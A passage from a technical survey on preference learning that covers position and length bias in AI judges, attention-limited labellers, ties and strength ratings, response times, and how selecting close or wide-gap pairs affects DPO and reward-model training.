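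The size of the bias varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the summary comparisons in which a judge picked the same position in both orders. Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second position in 794 of 795 of these, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106. GPT-4o-mini seems to lean the other way in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The second test is small, but a correction that works for a judge in one set-up may not work in another.

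Showing each pair equally often in both orders cancels a position bias, but a reliable majority then takes more labels than it would with an unbiased judge. Suppose a judge adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever response comes second. On a pair with a gap of 0.2 in log-odds, the better response wins 90% of the time in second place and 14% in first, which averages to 52%. It takes about 650 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time, compared with 270 for an unbiased judge.

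A developer can't do the same with length, because a response is equally long wherever it appears. In the newspaper test, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when the two differed by about 13 words on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer one won only 57%. Part of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

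People have biases of this kind too. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. For a given difference between the bars, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in its actual closeness to the target. This doesn't prove that looking longer causes the preference, because people may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

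### Large gaps that labellers overlook

A 50–50 split may also come from a large gap that labellers don't notice. The paracetamol answers that differ by one zero are an example. Xing's attention-limited model, from July 2026, describes such cases by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first response wins})}{P(\text{second response wins})}=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

Here Δ is the reward gap the labeller would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 for a labeller who misses the difference completely. The default η covers habits unrelated to the gap, such as preferring the first response or a familiar format.

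The table shows what happens to a pair with a gap of 4 as attention falls and η stays at zero.

| Attention β | Better response wins | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 55% | about 270 |
| 0.005 | 50.5% | about 27,000 |
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough |

A learner that assumes labellers pay full attention will estimate a gap of only 0.2 from the third row. If the responses concern a dangerous dose, that estimate greatly understates how much the choice matters.

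The last rows also show why Xing can't guarantee the right order after any fixed number of labels. Whatever the number, attention could be too low for it to be enough. A guarantee requires a lower bound on the product of attention and the gap. For example, if attention is never below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.4, the product is at least 0.2 and about 270 labels are enough. Xing proves a similar limit for learners that choose their own questions, so choosing questions well can't make up for a lack of attention either.

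More labels can even converge on the wrong ranking if attention varies between pairs. To illustrate this with one of Xing's examples, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

- A beats B 60% of the time, because labellers pay limited attention to the difference (β = 0.4).
- A beats C 60% of the time, because they pay even less attention to this one (β = 0.2).
- B beats C 88% of the time, because this difference is easy to see (β = 2).

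The majority label is correct for every pair. But if each pair has equally many labels, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores A at about 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. It ranks B first because B's decisive win over C counts for more than A's narrow win over B.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. In the experiment with tilted bars, the same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', which could reflect attention, effort or eyesight. Xing also looked for cycles that no set of rewards can reproduce in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The cycles were larger than expected by chance (p = 0.008), but they accounted for only about 0.001 bits per vote. Pooling different people and prompts can also produce such cycles, so this is weak evidence that attention causes them.

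If labellers are overlooking something, developers can help them notice it, for instance by giving them more time or better tools for checking facts. Developers can also try to get more information from each comparison by allowing richer answers, such as ties or strength ratings.

### How much ties and ratings could save

A tie option lets a labeller say that neither response is clearly better. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller forms a noisy impression of the reward gap and declares a tie if that impression falls within some threshold of zero. A strength rating reports how large the gap seemed to the labeller.

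The table shows how much ties and strength ratings could add in the best case, measured by the Fisher information that one answer carries about the reward gap. It assumes that the learner knows the tie threshold, that this threshold produces ties a third of the time when the rewards are equal, and that a perfect rating reports the labeller's impression exactly.

| Reward gap Δ | Choice only | Choice with a tie option | Perfect rating |
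|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.333 |

On a close pair, a tie option reduces the number of labels needed by only about 16%, and even a perfect rating by only about 26%. The same reductions apply to finding the better response, so at a gap of 0.2, the 270 labels needed become about 230 with a tie option and about 200 with perfect ratings. The reductions are small because the labeller's impression is noisy, and reporting it in more detail doesn't remove the noise.

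More detailed answers help much more on lopsided pairs than on close ones. At a gap of 4, a perfect rating gives as much information as about 19 choices. Ratings therefore remove much of the advantage that close pairs have for measuring gaps.

### Ties in practice

People use a tie option when pairs are very similar. In *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot learning, people judged which of two behaviours was closer to a given target. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they stated a preference, more than 80% of their answers were right, even on the most similar pairs. Allowing ties seems to have filtered out many guesses, but the study didn't force people to choose on those same pairs, so it doesn't show how accurate the guesses would have been.

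A learner can also avoid some ties by choosing better questions. In the user studies of *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), choosing questions by volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Choosing them by information gain avoided this, and people found those questions easier.

For AI judges, the results of allowing ties are mixed. When Zarei and colleagues added the answer "equal", swapping the summaries changed the verdict more often in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's rate of changed verdicts rose from 27% to 39%. It picked a different summary in each order on only 13% of pairs, but on another 26% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", yet its rate in the same layout rose from 53% to 70%, so offering a tie can change a judge's other choices.

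The tie option worked better when the judge compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as coherence or informativeness, and first wrote an analysis of each. Adding both the analysis and the tie option to judging by criterion reduced inconsistency by 44 to 65% in all eight settings.

Much of this consistency came from declaring ties. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51 to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29%. With the analysis but no tie option, they named a consistent winner on 37 to 73%. Only a comparison with human labels could show whether the extra ties mean that the judges stopped guessing between equal summaries or that they stopped reporting small but real differences.

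A tie from an AI judge may not mean the same thing as a tie from a person. Five of the six AI judges that Casu and colleagues tested declared ties more often than the human annotators did. A developer who mixes the two kinds of labels would have to estimate a separate tie threshold for each.

### Reports of indecision

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate two reasons for not choosing. In their model, each feature provides a reason for one option or the other, with a strength equal to the feature's weight times the difference between the options. The learner can compare two quantities:

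- The total strength of the reasons on both sides. If this is below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- The net strength, or the reasons for one option minus those for the other. If this is small relative to the total, the person is conflicted.

For the labeller who gives accuracy and warmth a weight of 1 each, two near-duplicates have a total strength of 0.2 and a net strength of 0 if one is 0.1 points more accurate and the other is 0.1 points warmer. If the differences are 2 points each, the net strength is still 0 but the total is 4. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the labeller is equally likely to choose either option in both cases, while Flanigan and Si's model can predict indifference in the first and conflict in the second.

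They tested the idea in simulations with five features, in which the learner chose its own questions. Error is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results after 100 questions were:

| Answers available to the learner | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Choices, plus reports of indifference or conflict | 0.014 |
| Forced choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 0.16 |
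| Choices only, after dropping every undecided answer | 0.34 |

When the learner used reports of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, but with forced choices it still hadn't reached that level after 100. Letting people distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no difference over a single "can't decide" option. The learner didn't need to know the thresholds in advance. Dropping undecided answers worked badly, partly because they aren't missing at random.

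This saving is much larger than the 16% calculated above for ties. The main reason is probably that the simulated people follow a rule whose form the learner knows, with fairly little noise, so each report of indecision rules out many possible weights. Real people may report indecision to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, and the saving may also be smaller when the learner can't choose its questions. The simulations don't prove that a saving of this size holds in general.

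The simulations also included undecided people who had to choose. On average, the learned rule for picking among options lost 0.5% of the available value when they flipped a coin, and 2.6% when they favoured the option most similar to themselves. In the worst single decision, the losses were 21% and 39% of the largest possible loss, respectively. The average losses are reassuringly small, but a developer who cares about rare, serious mistakes has more reason to allow indecision.

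*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) suggests that the same ratio affects decisions in general. In its model, a comparison gets easier as the difference in value grows and harder as the options' features become less alike. This complicates the advice to scale up a trade-off, for instance by asking about 10 points of accuracy and 12.5 points of warmth instead of 1 and 1.25. Both the reward gap and the difference between the features grow tenfold. If only the ratio matters, the larger trade-off is no easier to judge, and the hundredfold reduction in labels disappears.

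### Strength ratings in practice

Strength ratings contain information, but people don't use them as a fixed scale. In *Long-Term Composition of Human-Object Interactions* (2026), people compared animations from a new system with animations from two older ones and said how confident they were in each judgment.

| Confidence | Preferred the new system over FlowMDM | Preferred the new system over InterDiff |
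|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| Subtle | 67.2% | 93.0% |
| Near guess | 51.8% | 88.6% |

When people felt they were nearly guessing, they split almost evenly between the new system and FlowMDM, but chose the new system over InterDiff 89% of the time. A learner that treated every near guess as random would discard useful labels from the InterDiff comparison. These figures are shares of preferences, so they don't show how often people were right.

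A rating scale also requires the learner to infer what each person means by "slightly". Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Comparing Comparisons* by asking people to compare two pairs of options. In a distinguishability query, the labeller says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better option in that pair only. The first answer indicates which pair has the wider gap between its options, and the second gives a preference for the pair the labeller finds easier to judge.

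Asking a labeller which of two pairs is easier to tell apart can correct errors that ordinary comparisons leave in place. For example, the learner that scored three responses 0, 1 and 2 when their true rewards were 0, 0.2 and 4 treated the gaps between neighbouring responses as equal. If a labeller finds the best and middle responses easier to tell apart than the middle and worst, that shows the gaps are not equal. The answer still doesn't determine the overall scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 wouldn't change which gap is wider.

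Feng, Jiang and colleagues report faster learning and less effort for labellers, particularly in classical control tasks, where the size of a preference affects which behaviour is best. But for each query, the labeller must look at two pairs instead of one. With long chatbot responses, the extra reading could easily outweigh a modest reduction in the number of queries.

### Response times

Response times can indicate the strength of a preference without an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence builds up faster when the person values one option much more than the other, so slower answers suggest closer pairs.

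In the experiment with tilted bars, average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the widest gap. According to Xing's analysis, one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the size and direction of the gap together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is little for a single answer but far more than the choice carried.

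Response times, like ratings, help most on pairs where one option is strongly preferred. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) shows this in theory and in experiments. Even when nearly everyone picks the same option, people still answer faster as the preference gets stronger.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for large samples, its method learns at the same rate from estimates of the average response time for each question as it would from the true averages. The proof doesn't show how much the method improves on learning from choices alone, but the method clearly did better in experiments on image preferences.

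Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot responses, because people have to read them first. Feng, Wang and colleagues timed graduate students, who took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard one. Drift-diffusion predicts a difference in this direction, but the sets also contained different answers, and longer or denser texts take more time whatever the reward gap. A labeller who skims both responses and misses the extra zero will also answer quickly. To estimate a reward gap from response times, a developer needs to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading, and to tell whether a fast answer was careless.

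## Should close pairs be kept when training language models?

Experiments with DPO mostly favour dropping close pairs, while several experiments with reward models favour keeping at least some of them. These results conflict partly because "close" can refer to people's judgments, a reward model's scores or the language model's own probabilities.

### Meta's margin and filter

Meta has tried two ways of giving close pairs less influence. For Llama 2, in 2023, labellers rated how much better the winner was, and Meta subtracted a number m based on this rating inside the reward model's loss:

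$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

In the stronger of two versions, the margin m ranged from 0 for the closest pairs to 3 for the clearest. If the reward model already scores the winner 1 above the loser, a pair with an m of 3 pushes the scores apart about three times as strongly as a pair with an m of 0. Close pairs therefore stay in the data but count for less. Meta found that using the margin made the reward model somewhat more accurate, especially on clear pairs.

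For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta removed the margin term m from the loss because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew. Instead, it discarded pairs that labellers had rated as similar, for both reward models and DPO. Meta didn't publish a comparison with and without these pairs, so Llama 3's success isn't evidence that the filter helped.

### Why close pairs can be bad for DPO

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that every pair has the same weight at the first DPO update. The model being trained is still identical to the starting model, so DPO's formula assigns both responses the same reward, whatever the true gap between them. If people label according to the Bradley–Terry model, some labels on a close pair will favour the worse response and push the model the wrong way. The average push towards the better response is proportional to p − ½, where p is the probability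 that the label favours that response. This is 0.05 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.38 at a gap of 2. A close pair therefore takes as much computation as a clear one but, on average, moves the model only about an eighth as far in the right direction.

In many DPO datasets, a reward model labels each pair by picking the response with the higher score. If it scores two responses 7.1 and 7.0, DPO receives the same label as for scores of 9 and 2. The loss keeps falling as the language model separates the two responses, so training can widen a gap that should have stayed near zero.

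*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested how the score gap between paired images affects the training of an image generator. For each prompt, a reward model scored four images, which gave six possible pairs. Training with DPO on only the pair with the widest gap improved the generator fastest, and by the most in the end. Training on only the closest pair was slowest. Using all six pairs gave results in between, so the extra pairs didn't make up for their narrower gaps.

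The widest possible gap isn't always best, though. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 200 responses to each prompt. The best pairs for DPO usually matched a response about two standard deviations above the prompt's average reward with one about two below. Training on these pairs led to a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than training on conventional pairs. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, but they didn't make the model worse than it was before training.

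### Difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found a larger effect from dropping pairs that were hard to learn. They split the dataset in half, trained models with DPO on each half and measured the loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this three times and ranked all pairs by average loss. They then trained a new model on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO on all the pairs, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

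A difficult pair in this sense may not be close. The loss is highest when models trained on other data confidently predict the opposite of the label, so a clear pair with the wrong label could rank as more difficult than every true near-tie.

The number of difficult pairs worth keeping also depends on the model. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did best when trained on the easiest 64%, while the 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. Much larger models might benefit from nearly all the pairs, but Gao and colleagues didn't test any.

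### Wrong labels or close pairs

Filters that remove difficult pairs may work mainly by removing wrong labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets. Some of these scores will be wrong, but the scores and labels disagree often enough that many labels could be wrong too.

Gao and colleagues tested this explanation by flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached these pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But flipping helps only if most of the labels are wrong. If 55% of them are right, flipping them all leaves 45% right. The test is good evidence against systematic mislabelling, but it can't rule out the random noise that close pairs produce.

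They also flipped only the labels that contradicted a strong reward model, which raised the two win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. This is better evidence that label errors weren't the main problem, if the reward model was reliable on these pairs.

Difficult pairs can be useful when labellers take more care. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs similar to those their reward model judged badly. For each pair in a set with human-checked labels, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unchecked pool. They took eight if the reward model had picked the wrong winner, four if it had given the right winner a 55% chance, and one if it had given it a 98% chance. Language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

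Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data didn't improve the reward model. Adding checked pairs did, and adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped improved it further. A separate test started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and used three similar sets of pairs. The same annotators labelled all three sets, with more help each time.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
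|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of what mattered for this prompt | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

This test nearly isolates the effect of label quality, because the sets were similar and the annotators were the same. But the sets contained pairs of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from close pairs. To separate the effect of label noise from the effect of closeness, someone would have to train two models on the same close pairs, one with ordinary labels and one with carefully checked labels.

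### Whose estimate of the gap

To select pairs by their gap, a developer can estimate it from a reward model's scores. The language model in training provides another estimate, the implicit gap, based on how much more probable it makes one response than the other. *Less is More* (2025), which selects pairs with wide gaps, found that the two estimates correlate only weakly. Even pairs chosen for a wide gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about equally well on benchmarks. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since the widest of many noisy estimates are often wide because of errors.

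Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, used this difference to explain why some studies recommend wide gaps and others narrow ones. They score each pair by

$$|\text{gap according to the reward model}| - |\text{implicit gap}|$$

If the reward model's gap is 5 and the implicit gap is 0.5, the score is 4.5 and the pair is worth training on. If both gaps are about 5, the language model already separates the responses well enough. If both are about 0.2, there is little to learn. The score is highest when the reward model's gap is wide and the implicit gap is narrow, so the two recommendations are compatible.

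One experiment compared four ways of choosing 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs, to train Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Choosing pairs with wide reward-model gaps helped, as did choosing pairs with narrow implicit gaps, but a score combining the two worked best. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended questions. The number of pairs and the training method stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the selection rule. It doesn't compare either estimate with people's judgments of the gap.

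The absolute values in the formula protect against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the rule would select a mislabelled pair. Taking absolute values reduces the score to 0.7. GPT-4's judgments also matched the labels more often on pairs selected this way.

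But the formula also excludes some close pairs that could be valuable. Suppose two responses have a true gap of 0.2 and the language model has an implicit gap of 3. Correcting this exaggeration would be useful, yet the pair scores −2.8. Huang and colleagues chose the formula to suit DPO, which always trains the model to widen the winner's lead. Their theorem instead uses the absolute difference between the two gaps, so this pair would rank highly. The theorem shows that, in a simplified setting where labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, training on the pairs with the largest difference takes less than half as many updates as training on random pairs.

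*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also recommends pairs with small implicit gaps. This advice can be compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, who keep the pairs that are easy for a model trained with DPO, because Huang and colleagues measure the implicit gap before training, while Gao and colleagues measure the loss after training on other pairs. A pair that the model can't order at first but learns to order from similar examples would meet both criteria. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the preference for small implicit gaps, because it proves faster convergence for pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the model.

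### When a wide gap teaches the wrong thing

Training on pairs with a wide gap in quality can produce a poor reward model. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a reward model for fiction on pairs in which a human-written story beat one written by a language model. Training converged quickly, but the model then picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Xia and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise superficial features of human writing instead of quality.

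They replaced these pairs with pairs of stories both written by language models, one of which had seen how the human author continued the story. Adding pairs from other sources brought the training set to about 100,000 pairs, and the best reward model reached 75.0%.

Style differences changed along with the reward gap, since humans and models write differently. Another part of the final dataset suggests that style was the bigger problem. In about 30,000 pairs, the winner was a human-written story and the loser was a language model's rewrite with deliberate flaws, such as a spoiled ending. When Xia and colleagues replaced these pairs with stories from a larger and a smaller model, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Replacing them with human-guided continuations reduced it only to 72.8%. Human-written winners were evidently useful as long as the losers otherwise resembled them. The experiment therefore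 supports using pairs that are close in wording, though their reward gap may still be wide.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, built a dataset that could separate the effect of close pairs from that of noisy labels. Their reward models evaluate whether an AI agent has called software tools correctly. A fixed rule scores each response between 0 and 1 by comparing its calls with a reference, so even a pair with a narrow score difference gets the same label every time. They chose pairs with narrow, medium and wide differences. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.2% when pairs were sampled randomly instead. But random sampling also made the tasks simpler and upset the balance between data sources, so the drop can't be attributed to the mix of score differences.

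Hard-negative methods focus on rejected responses that the model still scores highly. *HPS* (2025), for example, trains the model to widen the gap between the best response and the rejected one with the highest estimated reward. As with Huang and colleagues' rule, the gap is small by the model's own estimate, but people may find the rejected response clearly worse.

The evidence is mixed on whether the conflict arises because DPO needs wide gaps and reward models don't. In the most direct test, Melikidze and colleagues found that rules that sought wide gaps helped DPO much more than reward models. But these rules also changed which responses appeared in the data, so gap size may not account for the whole difference. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, pairs with small implicit reward gaps worked well for both DPO and reward models.

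### Ranking a model's own answers

During reinforcement learning, a language model often writes responses of similar quality, so a reward model that can only distinguish good responses from terrible ones won't help much.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even ranking such responses correctly isn't enough for reinforcement learning. They use the variance of the rewards to measure how far a reward model separates a language model's likely responses. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses. If it is low, reinforcement learning has almost no difference in reward to learn from. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so it increases tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of a thousand.

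They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained new reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and UltraFeedback responses, and put all the models' rewards on a common scale. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy by taking the true rewards and shrinking the gaps between them.

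| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to make the point. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued, because long training with an inaccurate reward model can exploit its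 errors and lower the true reward.

This is an argument for training on the model's own responses, and many pairs of those will be close. In the experiment, this training doubled the variance and improved accuracy where it mattered, but reduced it on other texts. However, Razin and colleagues varied where the responses came from and didn't measure the effect of the gap itself. Exaggerating every small gap isn't a solution either. One public reward model produced the highest variance for every language model they tried and the largest increase in its own reward, but this didn't lead to a higher true reward.

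The size of the gaps matters less if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, however small its gaps.

### Best-of-N pairs and the amount of data

Studies that filter by gap often change the amount of data as well. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 points cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. It also increased the share of winners written by a stronger teacher model. A poor result at the highest threshold could therefore come from having too little data, and a good result could come from better winners.

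Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, varied the gap and the number of pairs separately. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a labeller picks the best as the winner. The loser is either picked at random from the others or is the worst response. When N is 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison.

The analysis is simplest if the loser comes from a separate draw. In that case, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and the learned reward depends only on a response's rank. If F is the share of the model's responses that are worse than a given one, and no single response is very common, the learned reward is approximately

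$$(N-1)\log F \quad\text{or}\quad (N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$$

up to a constant. The first expression is for random losers and the second for losers that are the worst of N. The table shows the gaps this implies.

| N | Random loser: 90th vs 50th percentile | Random loser: 99th vs 90th | Worst loser: 90th vs 50th | Worst loser: 99th vs 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
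| 16 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 33 | 36 |

The learned scores always put responses in the right order, but they don't preserve the size of the true gaps. Two responses that people find almost equally good get widely separated scores if many of the model's responses fall between them. Choosing the losing responses at random also leaves the best responses with similar scores, which is a drawback if the reward model later has to separate them.

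In practice, the winner and loser come from the same N responses, so the better response wins every time the pair appears and the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits. Pukdee and colleagues show that, as N grows, the gaps learned by reward models with a limited range still approach those of the simpler case.

A larger N widens all the gaps but reduces connectivity, because the data contain fewer comparisons among mediocre responses. The winner comes from the worse half of the model's responses 25% of the time when N is 2, 6% when N is 4, and almost never when N is 16. As N grows, nearly every pair contains one of the very best responses, and if the loser is the worst of N, nearly every pair compares one of the very best with one of the very worst.

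Which effect is stronger depends on the number of training pairs. In simulations, a large N was better when pairs were scarce. With 8,192 or more pairs, an N of 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than an N of 8. With real prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a large N again helped most when pairs were scarce, but its advantage shrank with more pairs and never reversed. This pattern fits Meta's experience that Llama 2's margin helped less as the data grew. The experiments isolate the effect of data quantity on reward models, but the labels came from another reward model, and DPO may behave differently.

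The best mix of responses also depends on what the reward model has to distinguish. On a safety dataset, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to mediocre responses, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones and so widen the gap the model learns between the two.

They recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, but this depends on how people find the best response. With real prompts, 2,048 pairs with an N of 16 worked as well as 8,192 pairs with an N of 2. If people can pick the best of 16 images at a glance, that saves three-quarters of the labelling. If they have to compare long texts two at a time, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. (The paper's figure of log₂ N, or 4, is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of comparisons.)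 The 2,048 pairs then require 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs.

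## Why might an explanation replace some comparisons?

An explanation can identify the features that matter, distinguish the effects of features that always occur together, or show that a close pair is a trade-off between two large differences. How many comparisons it replaces depends on how much the learner could have worked out from labels alone. Researchers have proved that explanations can replace many comparisons in simplified settings, but they have proved much less about explanations that people give in their own words.

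### Naming the features that matter

Suppose a person's reward depends on 3 features out of 100. The table compares the number of labels that three learners need, ignoring constants.

| What the learner does | Labels needed, in proportion |
|---|---|
| Estimates all 100 weights | 100 |
| Uses the fact that only a few features matter | 10.5 |
| Learns from explanations which 3 features matter | 3 |

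The 10.5 comes from the rate that Yao and colleagues proved for rewards with few relevant features. Explanations that name the three relevant features reduce the number of labels 33-fold for a learner that ignores sparsity, but only 3.5-fold for one that uses it optimally. With 10,000 features instead of 100, the reductions would be about 3,300-fold and 8-fold.

Naming features helps because a name carries more information than a label. Finding the right 3 features out of 100 takes about 17 bits. A label supplies at most one bit, while the name of a single feature can supply up to 6.6. If each explanation names one of the three relevant features at random, it takes an average of 5.5 explanations to name all three. A feature that seldom decides a comparison takes longer to appear. If 5% of explanations name it, it takes an average of 20 explanations to appear.

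The feature names in the explanations don't show how much each feature matters, so the learner still needs labels to estimate the three weights. On close pairs, estimating them with a typical error of 0.2 takes about 100 labels per feature, or about 300 in total, compared with about 10,000 without the explanations.

Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019), in *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, analysed this kind of help for a system that recommends articles. After each recommendation, the user gives a numerical rating and highlights words that influenced it. The upper bound on total regret over T recommendations grows as d√T for a standard learner with d features, as √(dkT) for a learner that uses the fact that only k features matter, and as k√T for one that also receives the highlighted words. For 3 relevant features out of 100, these bounds are in the ratio 100 to 17 to 3.

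Users may also highlight irrelevant words. Each irrelevant feature adds one weight for the learner to estimate, so seven of them would raise the number of weights from 3 to 10. Omitting a relevant feature does more damage, because the learner then ignores part of the reward in every later choice and its regret grows in proportion to T. To prevent this, the method keeps recommending some articles at random so that users can highlight features that haven't come up yet.

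These results are for numerical ratings, but a bound by Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, also applies to pairwise comparisons. They study linear classifiers, which predict a label from a weighted sum of features. Under a linear reward, predicting the winner from the feature differences is a problem of this kind. Training normally penalizes large weights on all features equally, and they propose to reduce the penalty on the features that a person has named. The part of their error bound that depends on the features is then proportional to

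$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert x_R\rVert^2 + \lVert x_O\rVert^2/c}{n}}$$

Here x_R contains the relevant features and x_O the others, n is the number of labels, and c is the factor by which the penalty differs between the two groups. If all 100 features have size 1 and 3 are relevant, the numerator is 100 with equal penalties, 4 when c is 97, and close to 3 when c is very large. The number of labels needed to keep the bound constant falls in the same proportion. This is again an upper bound, and the baseline is a learner that ignores sparsity.

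A word may not correspond neatly to a feature. Poulis and Dasgupta give the example of someone who labels a document "politics" and highlights "filibuster". The word is a good clue but rare, so the learner has to decide whether it stands for itself or for a whole topic. They analyse a model in which each highlighted word points to one or more topics. The learner counts how often each topic comes up with each label and assigns a label to a topic once the evidence is strong enough. If all the informative topics are about equally common, the number of labelled documents needed grows in proportion to the number of informative topics, and only logarithmically with the total number of topics. This guarantee holds despite occasional misreadings, but fails if the same misreading keeps recurring.

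In this model, explanations also save computation. Poulis and Dasgupta prove that finding any assignment of labels to topics that fits the data is NP-hard from labels alone. Explanations may therefore help in theory by making the search easier, even when the labels already contain enough information.

### Separating features that always coincide

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison in the training data shows the arm with a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box, so the learner can't tell whether size or colour matters.

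For example, suppose the boxes differ by one point in size and one point in redness. The reward gap is then the sum of the two weights, and we can learn only this sum from the labels.

| Weight of size | Weight of redness | Gap: large red minus small blue | Gap: large blue minus small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

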